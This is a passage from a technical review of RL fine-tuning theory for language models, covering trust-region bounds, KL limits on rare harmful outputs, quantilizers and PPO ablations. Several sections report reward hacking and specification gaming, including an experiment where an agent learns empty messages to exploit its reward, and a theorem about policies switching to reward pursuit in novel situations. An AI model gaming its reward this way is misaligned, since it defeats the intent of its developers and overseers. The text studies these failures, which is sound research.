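| Mixed, from KL | $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | 8.2 | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Mixed, from TV | $4T\alpha D$ | 4.1 | $2.4\times10^{-5}$ |

The two lowest values, 8.2 and 4.1, depend on more than the token KL. For 8.2, Li and colleagues assume $K$ is 0.01, although a worst-case token KL of 0.0001 would allow $K$ to reach 0.41. At 0.41 the same formula gives 52, which is worse than Pinsker-Marginal. For 4.1, they also assume $\alpha$ is 0.005 and $D$ is 0.05. They offer one more bound, Adaptive, which replaces the worst-case distance at each position with the average there, so it helps when the policy has changed at only a few positions. If the change is uniform,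 the Adaptive bound equals the Pinsker-Marginal bound.

### Whether the smaller bounds exclude anything

Li and colleagues claim the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. In the abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, they claim only that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds". This weaker claim fits the numbers better.

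A bound of 4.1 is still vacuous, though it is about 400 times smaller than 1,677. It guarantees an improvement only when the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, and no policy can gain more than 1. The proof does not fully use the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Doing so would halve the bound to about 2, which is still too large. Even a bound of 1 would certify nothing in practice. Every entry in the last column of the table would have to be a hundred times smaller to certify an update that raises the expected score by 0.01.

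A simpler argument, which needs no surrogate or improvement theorem, gives a tighter bound from the same assumptions. If the total variation distance $D$ between the distributions over whole responses is 0.05, the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most 0.05. The possible loss is therefore at most 0.05, about one-eightieth of the bound that Li and colleagues derive from the same value of $D$. Without that assumption, the worst-case token KL of 0.0001 still limits $D$, and therefore the loss, to 0.45. This argument cannot show that an update helps, because it limits gains and losses equally.

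### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues propose trust region masking to keep training within the bound's conditions. The rollout and training policies can differ even before an update, because the inference and training software compute slightly different probabilities. The method therefore stores the token probabilities that the inference software used, recomputes them with the current training weights, and calculates the KL divergence between the two at every token. If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, the method excludes the whole response from the gradient. The gradient is still divided by the original number of responses, so excluding responses makes the update smaller.

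They tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They evaluated it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. With ordinary PPO clipping, the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened and the score got worse, whereas with masking the gap stayed bounded and the score kept improving. Masking worked with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest token KL in a response or 0.001 on the average. Limits twice as loose failed separately but worked together.

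These runs support masking as a way to stabilise this kind of training. They don't support the guarantee, because a worst-case KL of 0.05 is five hundred times the token KL in the theoretical example and gives a Pinsker-Marginal bound of about 2,580 at 4,096 tokens.

The theorem also has a precondition that masking cannot enforce. The KL limit has to hold in every context that could arise, including those that no sample contains. When the method rejects a response, it has found a context where the limit fails, so each rejected response is a counterexample to the precondition. If the precondition did hold, the method would never reject anything. Li and colleagues themselves make the key point when they criticise methods that mask single tokens: zeroing part of the gradient leaves the two policies exactly as they were. The same is true when the mask covers a whole response. (The check also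 takes place before the gradient step, so it doesn't measure the policy that the step produces.)

At one point the paper treats a high acceptance rate as evidence that the limit holds everywhere, and recommends keeping the rate above 70%. But at 70%, three responses in ten contain a violation. Even if all 500 responses in a sample pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of responses violate the limit, whereas the theorem allows no violations.

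Limiting the average KL divergence does not solve the problem either. As with TRPO's average limit, a large change in a rare context can have little effect on the average, and Li and colleagues prove that a small average never guarantees a small maximum. If the policies differ only in a context that occurs once in 100,000 responses, a KL divergence of 1 there adds only 0.00001 to the average total per response.

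In an appendix, Li and colleagues give a guarantee that drops the precondition. It divides responses into accepted and rejected ones and charges for the rejections:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L_{\text{masked}}-B-r-D$$

Here $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the surrogate gain over accepted responses, $B$ bounds its error, $r$ is the share of responses rejected, and $D$ is again the distance between the distributions over whole responses. This formula better reflects the effect of rejection, since it subtracts 0.01 for each percentage point of responses rejected. But it cannot guarantee an improvement when the surrogate is accurate, because the true gain over accepted responses is at most $D$ and the formula requires a surrogate gain larger than $D$ plus two other terms. The appendix also includes the caveat that a high acceptance rate does not limit the difference between the full and masked surrogates.

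In practice, rejecting on the maximum is also more likely to discard long responses. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens pass, but only 19% of those with 16,384. The model then learns mostly from short answers, although hard problems often need long ones. Li and colleagues describe this bias and suggest variants that use length-adjusted averages.

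Frequent rejections may have contributed to a poor result for masking on the maximum in an outside test. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained four Qwen3 models with several methods and measured average accuracy on the AIME contests of 2024 to 2026. On the 8-billion-parameter base model, masking on the maximum reached 26.7%, against 24.0% for ordinary GRPO. On a 30-billion-parameter model with responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, it reached only 20.3%, against 38.2% for GRPO. The larger model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Small numerical differences can change the selection, which would be another reason for frequent rejections.

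### Bounds on maximum and average distance

Qi and colleagues reach the same $T^2$ bound by another route, which also produces a bound on the average. They start from an exact formula for the gain:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=L_\mu(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}(r_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}r_j\Big)\Big]$$

The second term is the surrogate's error. For each token, it multiplies the change at that token by the change in everything that follows. The average size of $r_t-1$ is twice the total variation between the two policies at token $t$, and the average size of the last bracket is twice the total variation between their continuations.

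If no token has a total variation above $\alpha$, the continuations after token $t$ differ by at most $(T-t)\alpha$, and the sum gives the classical penalty. Qi and colleagues get their other bound by using only the fact that the continuations cannot differ by more than 1. With $\xi$ for the largest reward in size and $\bar D$ for the expected sum of the token-level distances along a response, the two results are

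$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L_\mu(\pi)-2\xi T(T-1)\alpha^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L_\mu(\pi)-4\xi\bar D$$

The bound with $\bar D$ contains no $T^2$, and it uses an average, which can be estimated from samples, unlike a maximum over all contexts. With $\xi=1$ and a total variation of 0.005 at every token of a 4,096-token response, the classical penalty is 839 and the average-based penalty is 82. The average-based penalty is below 1 only if $\bar D$ is below 0.25, which requires an average total variation per token below about 0.00006.

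However, the average-based bound cannot guarantee an improvement at any distance between the policies. The surrogate multiplies the reward by the sum of the terms $r_t-1$, so it is at most $2\xi\bar D$. The penalty is always $4\xi\bar D$, so the guaranteed change in expected reward is at most $-2\xi\bar D$. A lemma in the same paper shows that the distance between the distributions over whole responses is at most $\bar D$, so the expected reward cannot fall by more than $2\xi\bar D$, whatever the surrogate's value. The average-based bound is correct, but it is never tighter than this simpler limit.

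The classical penalty can be smaller than the surrogate gain only for very small updates. With rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate gain is at most $T\alpha$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is the share of probability moved in the context where the policy changes most. The penalty $2T(T-1)\alpha^2$ is below $T\alpha$ only if $\alpha$ is less than $1/(2(T-1))$. At 4,096 tokens, this limit is about 0.00012, or 0.012% of the probability.

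### Improvement theorems in two recent methods

Two papers from autumn 2026 extend the older discounted bound instead. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026), Cai, Guo and colleagues generalise TRPO's theorem from total variation and KL divergence to a large family of distance measures. For each measure, they find a constant that converts it into squared total variation, and they substitute the result into the old penalty. They conclude that a sufficiently small limit on any of these measures guarantees steady improvement. The penalty still depends on the largest distance in any context. It also still contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it has no finite value when training uses no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

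Their algorithm does not limit that largest distance. Like PPO, it clips based on an estimate at the sampled token. In the best-performing version, the estimate uses KL divergence and weights the change by the token's probability under the rollout policy, so a rare token can become many times more likely before clipping begins. This version raised average scores by 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding compared with the standard PPO rule. The theorem covers both PPO's distance measure and the new one, so it does not explain the difference in scores.

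The other paper concerns agents, which act in an environment over many turns. Developers often shrink a trained model before they deploy it. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that shrinking an agent's network by removing 20% of the channels in its feed-forward layers nearly destroyed its performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. To prevent this, they add noise to the network during training. They extend TRPO's theorem to give a condition under which an update improves most of the noisy versions of the policy. The condition for improving 95% of them is that the guaranteed average gain is at least 4.4 times the standard deviation of the gain across versions. The guaranteed gain is a discounted TRPO bound with its usual worst-case penalty.

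In this setting one action is a whole message, so the horizon counts turns instead of tokens. In the worst case, this shorter horizon does not reduce the penalty. An agent that writes 50 messages of 80 tokens has a horizon of 50, but the distance per action can be 80 times the distance per token. Since the penalty contains the squares of both the horizon and the distance, it is about the same as for 4,000 separate tokens. In practice, Wang and colleagues use the theorem to decide where to put the noise, adding less to channels to which the gain is more sensitive. They estimate the sensitivities from the training samples and make the updates with PPO clipping, which does not enforce the theorem's distance limit.

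### Using a vacuous bound to design a method

Mao and colleagues use a bound of this kind that accounts for each token's position. In the exact formula above, a change at token $t$ combines with the changes after it, so an early change can cause a larger error than a late one. Their bound weights each token's distance in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. Existing methods do not account for position. For example, DPPO, by Qi and colleagues, applies the same limit on total variation at every token.

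CPPO, the method of Mao and colleagues, makes the limit stricter at the start of a response and looser towards the end. It also keeps a running average of the distances, giving early tokens more weight, and tightens the limit on the next token once this average exceeds a budget. In both cases, the method blocks only updates that would move a token's ratio further from 1.

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they set the limit on total variation at 0.15 for the first token, rising to about 0.19 for the last, and the budget at 0.015. If the policies stayed within these limits, the penalty in their theorem would be one eighth of the penalty for a uniform limit of 0.15. But with responses of about 8,000 tokens, it would still be more than 350,000, so even with this reduction the theorem guarantees nothing about these runs.

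CPPO nevertheless scored between 1.9 and 5.6 percentage points higher than DPPO on the four models, with the largest difference on the model that wrote the longest responses. Mao and colleagues also ran a control that assigned the same set of limits to positions at random. It scored lower than CPPO, so the benefit came at least partly from stricter limits at early positions, which is consistent with the bound. All the methods' scores are somewhat inflated, because Mao and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same contest problems on which they report results.

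Even when its constants are useless, a bound can show which quantities make the surrogate less accurate, and experiments can then test whether controlling them helps. The method a bound suggests isn't always the best one, though. All of Li and colleagues' bounds depend on the largest token-level distance, which suggests masking on the maximum instead of the average. In tests by Mao and colleagues, masking on the average scored higher on all four models, despite its weaker theoretical support.

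## What a limit on distance from the original model proves about rare bad outputs

If the new policy's distribution over whole responses stays close enough to the reference policy's, then outputs the reference policy almost never produced must stay rare, whatever the reward was. This guarantee is more modest than the improvement bounds, which are meant to show that training makes a model better, but it is arguably more relevant to safety, because a decent original model very seldom produces the worst outputs, such as working malware. However, developers usually track KL divergence, which must be extremely small to give a useful bound on the probability of rare outputs.

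### From a KL divergence to the probability of one event

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as "contains working malware". Let $q$ be the probability of a yes under the reference policy and $p$ the probability under the new one. If we record only the yes or no, each policy becomes a biased coin. Discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the coins is at most the divergence $K$ between the policies:

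$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ K$$

*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, derives this inequality by splitting the full divergence into the coin's part and two other terms, one for differences among the "yes" responses and one for differences among the rest. Neither term can be negative, so dropping them gives the inequality. Both are zero if the new policy shifts probability from ordinary responses to bad ones but keeps the proportions within each group. The worst case is therefore attainable, and no proof that uses only $K$ could give a tighter bound.

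Here are the worst cases for an output that the reference policy produces once in a million responses. The divergence is measured from the new policy to the reference, as in a reference penalty.

| KL, in nats | Highest $p$ that the KL allows | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Limit if no response becomes more than $e^K$ times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% | 0.0003% |
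| 4.1 | 34% | none | 0.006% |
| 10 | 76% | none | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | none | none | none |

Even a divergence of 0.01 nats allows the bad output to become about 1,600 times as common. To guarantee that it becomes less than twice as common, $K$ would have to be below 0.0000004. Once $K$ reaches $\ln(1/q)$, which is 13.8 nats, the new policy could produce the bad output every time. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) gives a general bound of this kind, which likewise applies only while the divergence is at most $\ln(1/q)$.

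Pinsker's inequality gives the simpler bound that $p$ exceeds $q$ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to bound the change in a model's average rate of harm. The bound is adequate when the rate is 20 or 30%, but for the one-in-a-million output when $K$ is 0.01 nats, it is 45 times weaker than the exact inequality.

The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. If $K$ instead limits the divergence from the old policy to the new one, as in TRPO, an output with an original probability of zero can rise to $1-e^{-K}$, or about 1% when $K$ is 0.01 nats.

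A developer could easily miss the worst case, whichever estimator the code uses. At 0.01 nats, about one response in 640 is bad. The divergence comes entirely from these bad responses, while every other response has a log-ratio just below zero. A sample of 500 responses has a 46% chance of containing no bad ones, in which case the measured divergence would be close to zero.

### Long responses and useful training

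Training logs often record KL per token. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4.1 nats over a 4,096-token response. At that total, an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the original model can have a probability of up to 34% under the fine-tuned model. At about 13,800 tokens, the same average puts no limit on that probability, and reasoning models often write longer responses than that.

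Useful changes also require divergence from the reference, so developers cannot simply keep the model closer to it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, applies the coin inequality to correct answers to find the least divergence that an improvement requires. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.6 nats on that problem. A budget of 1.6 nats also allows the probability of a one-in-a-million output to rise to 15%. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the success rate could rise from 1% to only 2.7%. A KL limit strict enough to exclude rare harm would therefore also exclude much of the improvement that developers use reinforcement learning to achieve.

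Recipes that drop the reference penalty do not limit this distance. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert lists the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, as examples. His own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe in an agent that works at a computer terminal, but also lowered the reward. Their final recipe left it out. The coin inequality still holds for such models because it holds for any two distributions, but $K$ is then whatever value the training run produces.

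### Limits that multiply the original probability

If fine-tuning keeps the total variation distance from the original model to at most $D$, an output with original probability $q$ has a new probability $p\le q+D$. With $D=0.01$, an output's probability can rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, attribute this weakness to using the same worst-case gap for every event, common or rare.

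A cap on the probability ratio of whole responses limits rare bad outputs much better than a KL limit does. If no response becomes more than $c$ times as likely, summing over the bad responses gives $p\le cq$. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses such a cap to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work, compared with a "safe" model that never saw the work. It also shows that a KL limit gives a similar bound if the log-ratio stays close to its average except with some probability $\delta$, which is then added to the bound. For a one-in-a-million output, $\delta$ would have to be about one in a million, which is very hard to verify.

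Best-of-$N$ sampling shows how much information a KL figure loses. It draws $N$ responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. The result can be bad only if at least one of the draws was bad, so

$$p\le1-(1-q)^N$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling makes any event at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that no smaller limit holds for every event when scores never tie. With $N=10$, a bad output that the original model produces one time in a million appears at most ten times in a million. The KL divergence of best-of-10 from the original model is at most 1.4 nats, and someone who knew only that number could not rule out a rate of 13% for the same bad output.

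Kulynych and Asoodeh also estimate the exact worst case for every $q$ at once, using samples from one model and the probabilities that both models assign to them. They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing the model run in the software developers had used to test it and the same model run in faster inference software. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the predicted range for the compliance rate stayed within 5 percentage points of the original rate. When they also compressed the weights, the ranges became wide. The method is promising for such audits, but with $n$ samples it resolves original probabilities only in steps of $1/n$, so it would need millions of samples for one-in-a-million outputs.

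Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent built around a ratio cap. It ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, for example, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was originally. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, or a hundred times if the agent picks from the top 1%. This bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one that nobody thought to specify.

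Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no other strategy has a better guarantee in that setting. The advantage disappears if the score can also underrate good actions without limit. In Carey's experiments on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, quantilizers did better by the intended measure than reinforcement learning on a flawed score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and only when restricted to the top 1%. In pinball, the only task that met the theorem's condition, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

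PPO's clipping interval applies to individual tokens, so it does not cap the ratio for a whole response. Even if it held every token's ratio to 1.2, the factors would multiply along the response and could reach a million after 76 tokens. Quantilizers have the same problem with repeated decisions, as a comment on the forum post *Explained Simply* points out. If a disaster requires the same one-in-ten choice on six separate occasions, the trusted distribution causes it once in a million times, but a quantilizer that takes the top 10% on each occasion may cause it every time.

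### How small updates add up

Post-training consists of hundreds or thousands of updates. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the original model is at most the sum of the steps. If each update moves the distribution over whole responses by up to 0.05, the sum reaches 1 after 20 updates. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the limit then rules nothing out. The actual distance may be much smaller, since steps can cancel, but the step constraint doesn't guarantee this. If each update instead caps the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the caps multiply across updates.

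KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so the divergences of successive updates can sum to far less than the divergence from the original model. Suppose that each update has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the policy before it, and raises the probability of one bad output as much as this allows. The probability goes from one in a million to 0.16% after the first update, then to 1.0%, 2.7% and 5.3%, and passes 50% at the twelfth. The twelve divergences sum to 0.12 nats, but the final policy's divergence from the original model is at least 6.2 nats. If that divergence were only 0.12 nats, the probability of the bad output could not exceed 1.4%.

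For this reason, a developer who wants to make a statement about the original model has to measure the distance to that model. The sum of the step limits is not a substitute. Neither is the distance to a reference model that is replaced during training, as in the *DeepSeek-R1* run, because each replacement resets the measured distance to zero.

### The prompts that a measurement covers

All these results apply only to the prompts on which the distance is measured. When the KL is an average over prompts, the limit on $p$ is also an average, so it has the same weakness as TRPO's average limit. A KL of 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.01 nats to the average, but on that prompt, an output that was one in a million can appear up to 76% of the time.

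The limit does not apply to prompts outside the measured distribution. A divergence measured on mathematics problems, for example, proves nothing about requests for medical advice. *ThinkSafe* states that its own analysis does not establish that safe behaviour carries over to a different distribution of prompts. Vyas and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their condition separately for every prompt, but this requirement is much stronger and cannot be verified with an average over prompts.

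The reference policy's own rate $q$ also depends on the prompt, so an average rate of one in a million gives little protection against a user who looks for prompts that raise it. If a prompt contains a protected text and asks the model to print it, even Vyas and colleagues' safe model will print it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a blend of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, and shows that suitable prompts can bring out the bad one however small its nonzero share. If each sentence of a prompt makes the bad component ten times more plausible relative to the good one, a share of one in a million rises to 50% after six sentences and 91% after seven.

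### When the reference policy is an imitation

People usually trust a reference policy because it learned to predict human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether a policy that stays close to such an imitator also stays close to the people being imitated.

Keeping a new policy close to an imitator of a trusted person does not necessarily keep it close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in 200 times but otherwise acts identically. By the usual standard the imitation is excellent, since the KL divergence from person to imitator is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator is at distance zero from it, but the divergence from the new policy to the person is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

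Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of all possible computer programs. It gives more weight to programs that fit the record of human behaviour, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until something happens that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing reward. The record fits both programs equally well, so the imitator has to keep some weight on the longer one. A policy trained on reward can behave like that longer program, and its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is then limited to roughly the number of extra bits, regardless of what people would have done in the new situation.

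More training data barely helps. As the simplest unprecedented events occur in the data, the simplest one left takes longer to describe, but the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

It is less clear how much this matters for a real limit, because the theorem gives no number for an actual language model. A lifetime limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of code, and the extra program has to contain a search procedure and a description of the reward. So the theorem does not show that a lifetime limit of 20 nats is too high. But developers do not set lifetime limits. A model that diverges from the original by 4.1 nats on each response accumulates 4,100 nats over a thousand responses. That is about 5,900 bits, or 740 characters, which is enough for a short program.

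Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Under a limit on total variation, they prove, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise expected reward, even if the reference policy is the trusted person. With a limit of 0.05, the new policy can give 5% of its probability to something the person would never do. A finite KL divergence at least keeps impossible outputs impossible. (Language models give every token some probability, however, so hardly any output is strictly impossible for them.)

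Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, as both the reference policy and part of the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. They first tried the usual fixed penalty, but the reward from a successful strategy outweighed it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built the policy network so that its total KL divergence over an episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

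With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself gave more of them a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. In longer episodes with the same total limit, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, although the average divergence per token was lower.

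Under a limit of 10 nats, training can make an event certain only if its original probability was at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent while a student talks, so they infer that Mixtral gives this simple pattern too high a probability and that training exploited the error. The inference is reasonable, but they did not check it against any data. The experiment also involves no unprecedented event or planning, and a silent teacher is harmless. It does show that a fairly small limit on the total divergence can allow a complete change of behaviour, provided that the new behaviour is simple and the reference model readily continues it.

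Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put an action at 20%, 10% and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. These requests become rare over time. As long as the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, and anything the person would never do keeps a probability of zero. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are wary of approximating it with a handful of models, since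 the handful might leave out the correct one.

### Objections to relying on the original model

A reader commenting on a forum post about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this. They say they aim for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, and concede that staying close to human behaviour may rule out the best results.

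Another reader doubted that imitation is the weaker part of the system, arguing that where we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably also extrapolate what normal behaviour would be. The reply was that rewards can be extrapolated further, since we can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if no human would have taken some of the steps. This seems right for tasks whose results are easy to check, but it means that a strict limit on distance from the original model gives up the most on those same tasks.

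*How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* suggests that small changes in the distribution over actions make bizarre strategies less likely, though its author would rather limit changes in outcomes. One commenter on the post thinks that the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural, so a model could still write pages of fluent prose leading up to a blatant exploit of its reward. In principle, a limit on whole responses does cover plans and outcomes. Whether a response pursues a certain plan is a yes-or-no property, so the coin inequality applies to it. The commenter's worry is still justified in practice, because a model can adopt a plan without diverging much from the original. If the original model pursues a plan in one response out of a hundred, making the plan certain takes only 4.6 nats, and the sentences that carry it out can remain ordinary.

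### Training as Bayesian inference

The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac1{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and training approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward were perfect. With it, the ideal result keeps much of the original model's variety.

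The formula also limits how much more likely any response can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ the factor is 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$ it is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million output can reach 2.2%. With $\beta=0.04$ it is 72 billion, too large to limit any output that matters here. This limit holds for the ideal policy, which real training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this failure from having the wrong target distribution. An error in the reward makes the target wrong, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not correct for such errors when very large ones are too common.

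If the original model is unsafe, staying close to it can preserve its harmful behaviour. Where the reward does not distinguish a harmful response from a harmless one, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. The coin inequality also limits how far the probability of a harmful response can fall, just as it limits how far it can rise. If a pretrained model gives a harmful answer to 20% of a certain kind of request, a policy within 0.01 nats of it on those requests must still give a harmful answer to at least 14.5% of them. Removing the behaviour completely requires a distance of at least 0.22 nats, which would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million output to rise above 2%.

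## Ablations on simulated robots

The guarantees behind TRPO and PPO are vacuous at ordinary settings, but both methods usually learn well on simulated robots, so something else must explain their success. Researchers have looked for the explanation by running ablations, in which they remove or swap one part of a training program, train new agents and compare the scores. Most of these experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a humanoid earns reward mainly for moving forward without falling. The policy is a small neural network that starts with random weights.

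### Nine details in the PPO code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares OpenAI's standard PPO program with the paper that introduced PPO. It finds nine changes to the training procedure that the original paper omits or barely mentions.

| Detail | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Trains the value network on a clipped loss modelled on PPO's own |
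| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards |
| Initialisation | Starts from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Reduces the optimiser's step size during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a fixed limit, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
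| Observation clipping | Cuts inputs off, usually at ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the gradient if its total length exceeds 0.5 |

They had enough computing power for a full ablation of only the first four details: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and annealing. On Humanoid and Walker2d, they trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations, found the best learning rate for each, and compared five runs per combination at that rate, for a total of 80 agents per task. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each changed the spread of final scores considerably, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores. Value clipping is not among the details they single out as important.

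However, annealing lowers the learning rate, which makes the policy move less in each iteration. A program without annealing therefore also has a looser trust region in practice.

### PPO against TRPO

PPO had a reputation for outperforming TRPO, and people credited clipping. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of PPO's implementation details. They trained agents with PPO-M, which is PPO without those details, and TRPO+, which adds them to TRPO. Each average in the table comes from at least 80 agents.

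| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| AAI (effect of the algorithm) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| ACLI (effect of the details) | 557 | 421 | 444 |

The last two rows are their contrast measures, average algorithmic improvement and average code-level improvement:

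$$\mathrm{AAI}=\max\{|\text{PPO}-\text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M}-\text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\mathrm{ACLI}=\max\{|\text{PPO}-\text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+}-\text{TRPO}|\}$$

(For Hopper, the averages in the table give an ACLI of 423 instead of the published 421.)

On Humanoid, ordinary PPO scores 220 points higher than ordinary TRPO, but TRPO with the same implementation details as PPO scores 224 points higher than PPO. Someone who compared only the two published programs would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm for this task.

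Although both measures are called averages, each takes the larger of two differences and ignores its sign, which hides some of the pattern. On Humanoid, for example, adding the details to PPO gained only 132 points, less than the gap between PPO and TRPO+. Engstrom and colleagues write that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the details are fixed, but their 95% confidence intervals on Humanoid for PPO (785 to 827) and TRPO+ (979 to 1,083) are far apart. If we average the signed differences instead, the details add 408, 397 and 288 points on the three tasks, while using PPO instead of TRPO changes the score by +93, +73 and −68. The details still matter at least four times as much as the algorithm, so the paper's main conclusion holds.

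The comparison also favored TRPO+ in some ways. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO+, whereas PPO used the combination in OpenAI's program. They also varied the KL limit of TRPO+ on a schedule during training, as a counterpart to annealing. Some of the 444 points that TRPO gained on Humanoid may come from the longer search or from a better-chosen step constraint.

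### Why clipping cannot hold the ratio

Clipping has no effect on the first step of an iteration, when every importance ratio is still 1, so the length of that step depends on the steepness of the surrogate and on the optimiser. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this step can take the policy far outside the clipping interval. Döring and colleagues start their convergence proof from the same fact, treating each PPO iteration as one ordinary policy-gradient step followed by surrogate steps.

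If $\epsilon=0$, the interval contains only the number 1, and a real constraint would keep the policy from changing. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that PPO can still learn at this setting, and that many passes over each batch can help. They attribute this to overshooting and to momentum in Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps moving the weights in the direction of past gradients after the current gradient has become zero.

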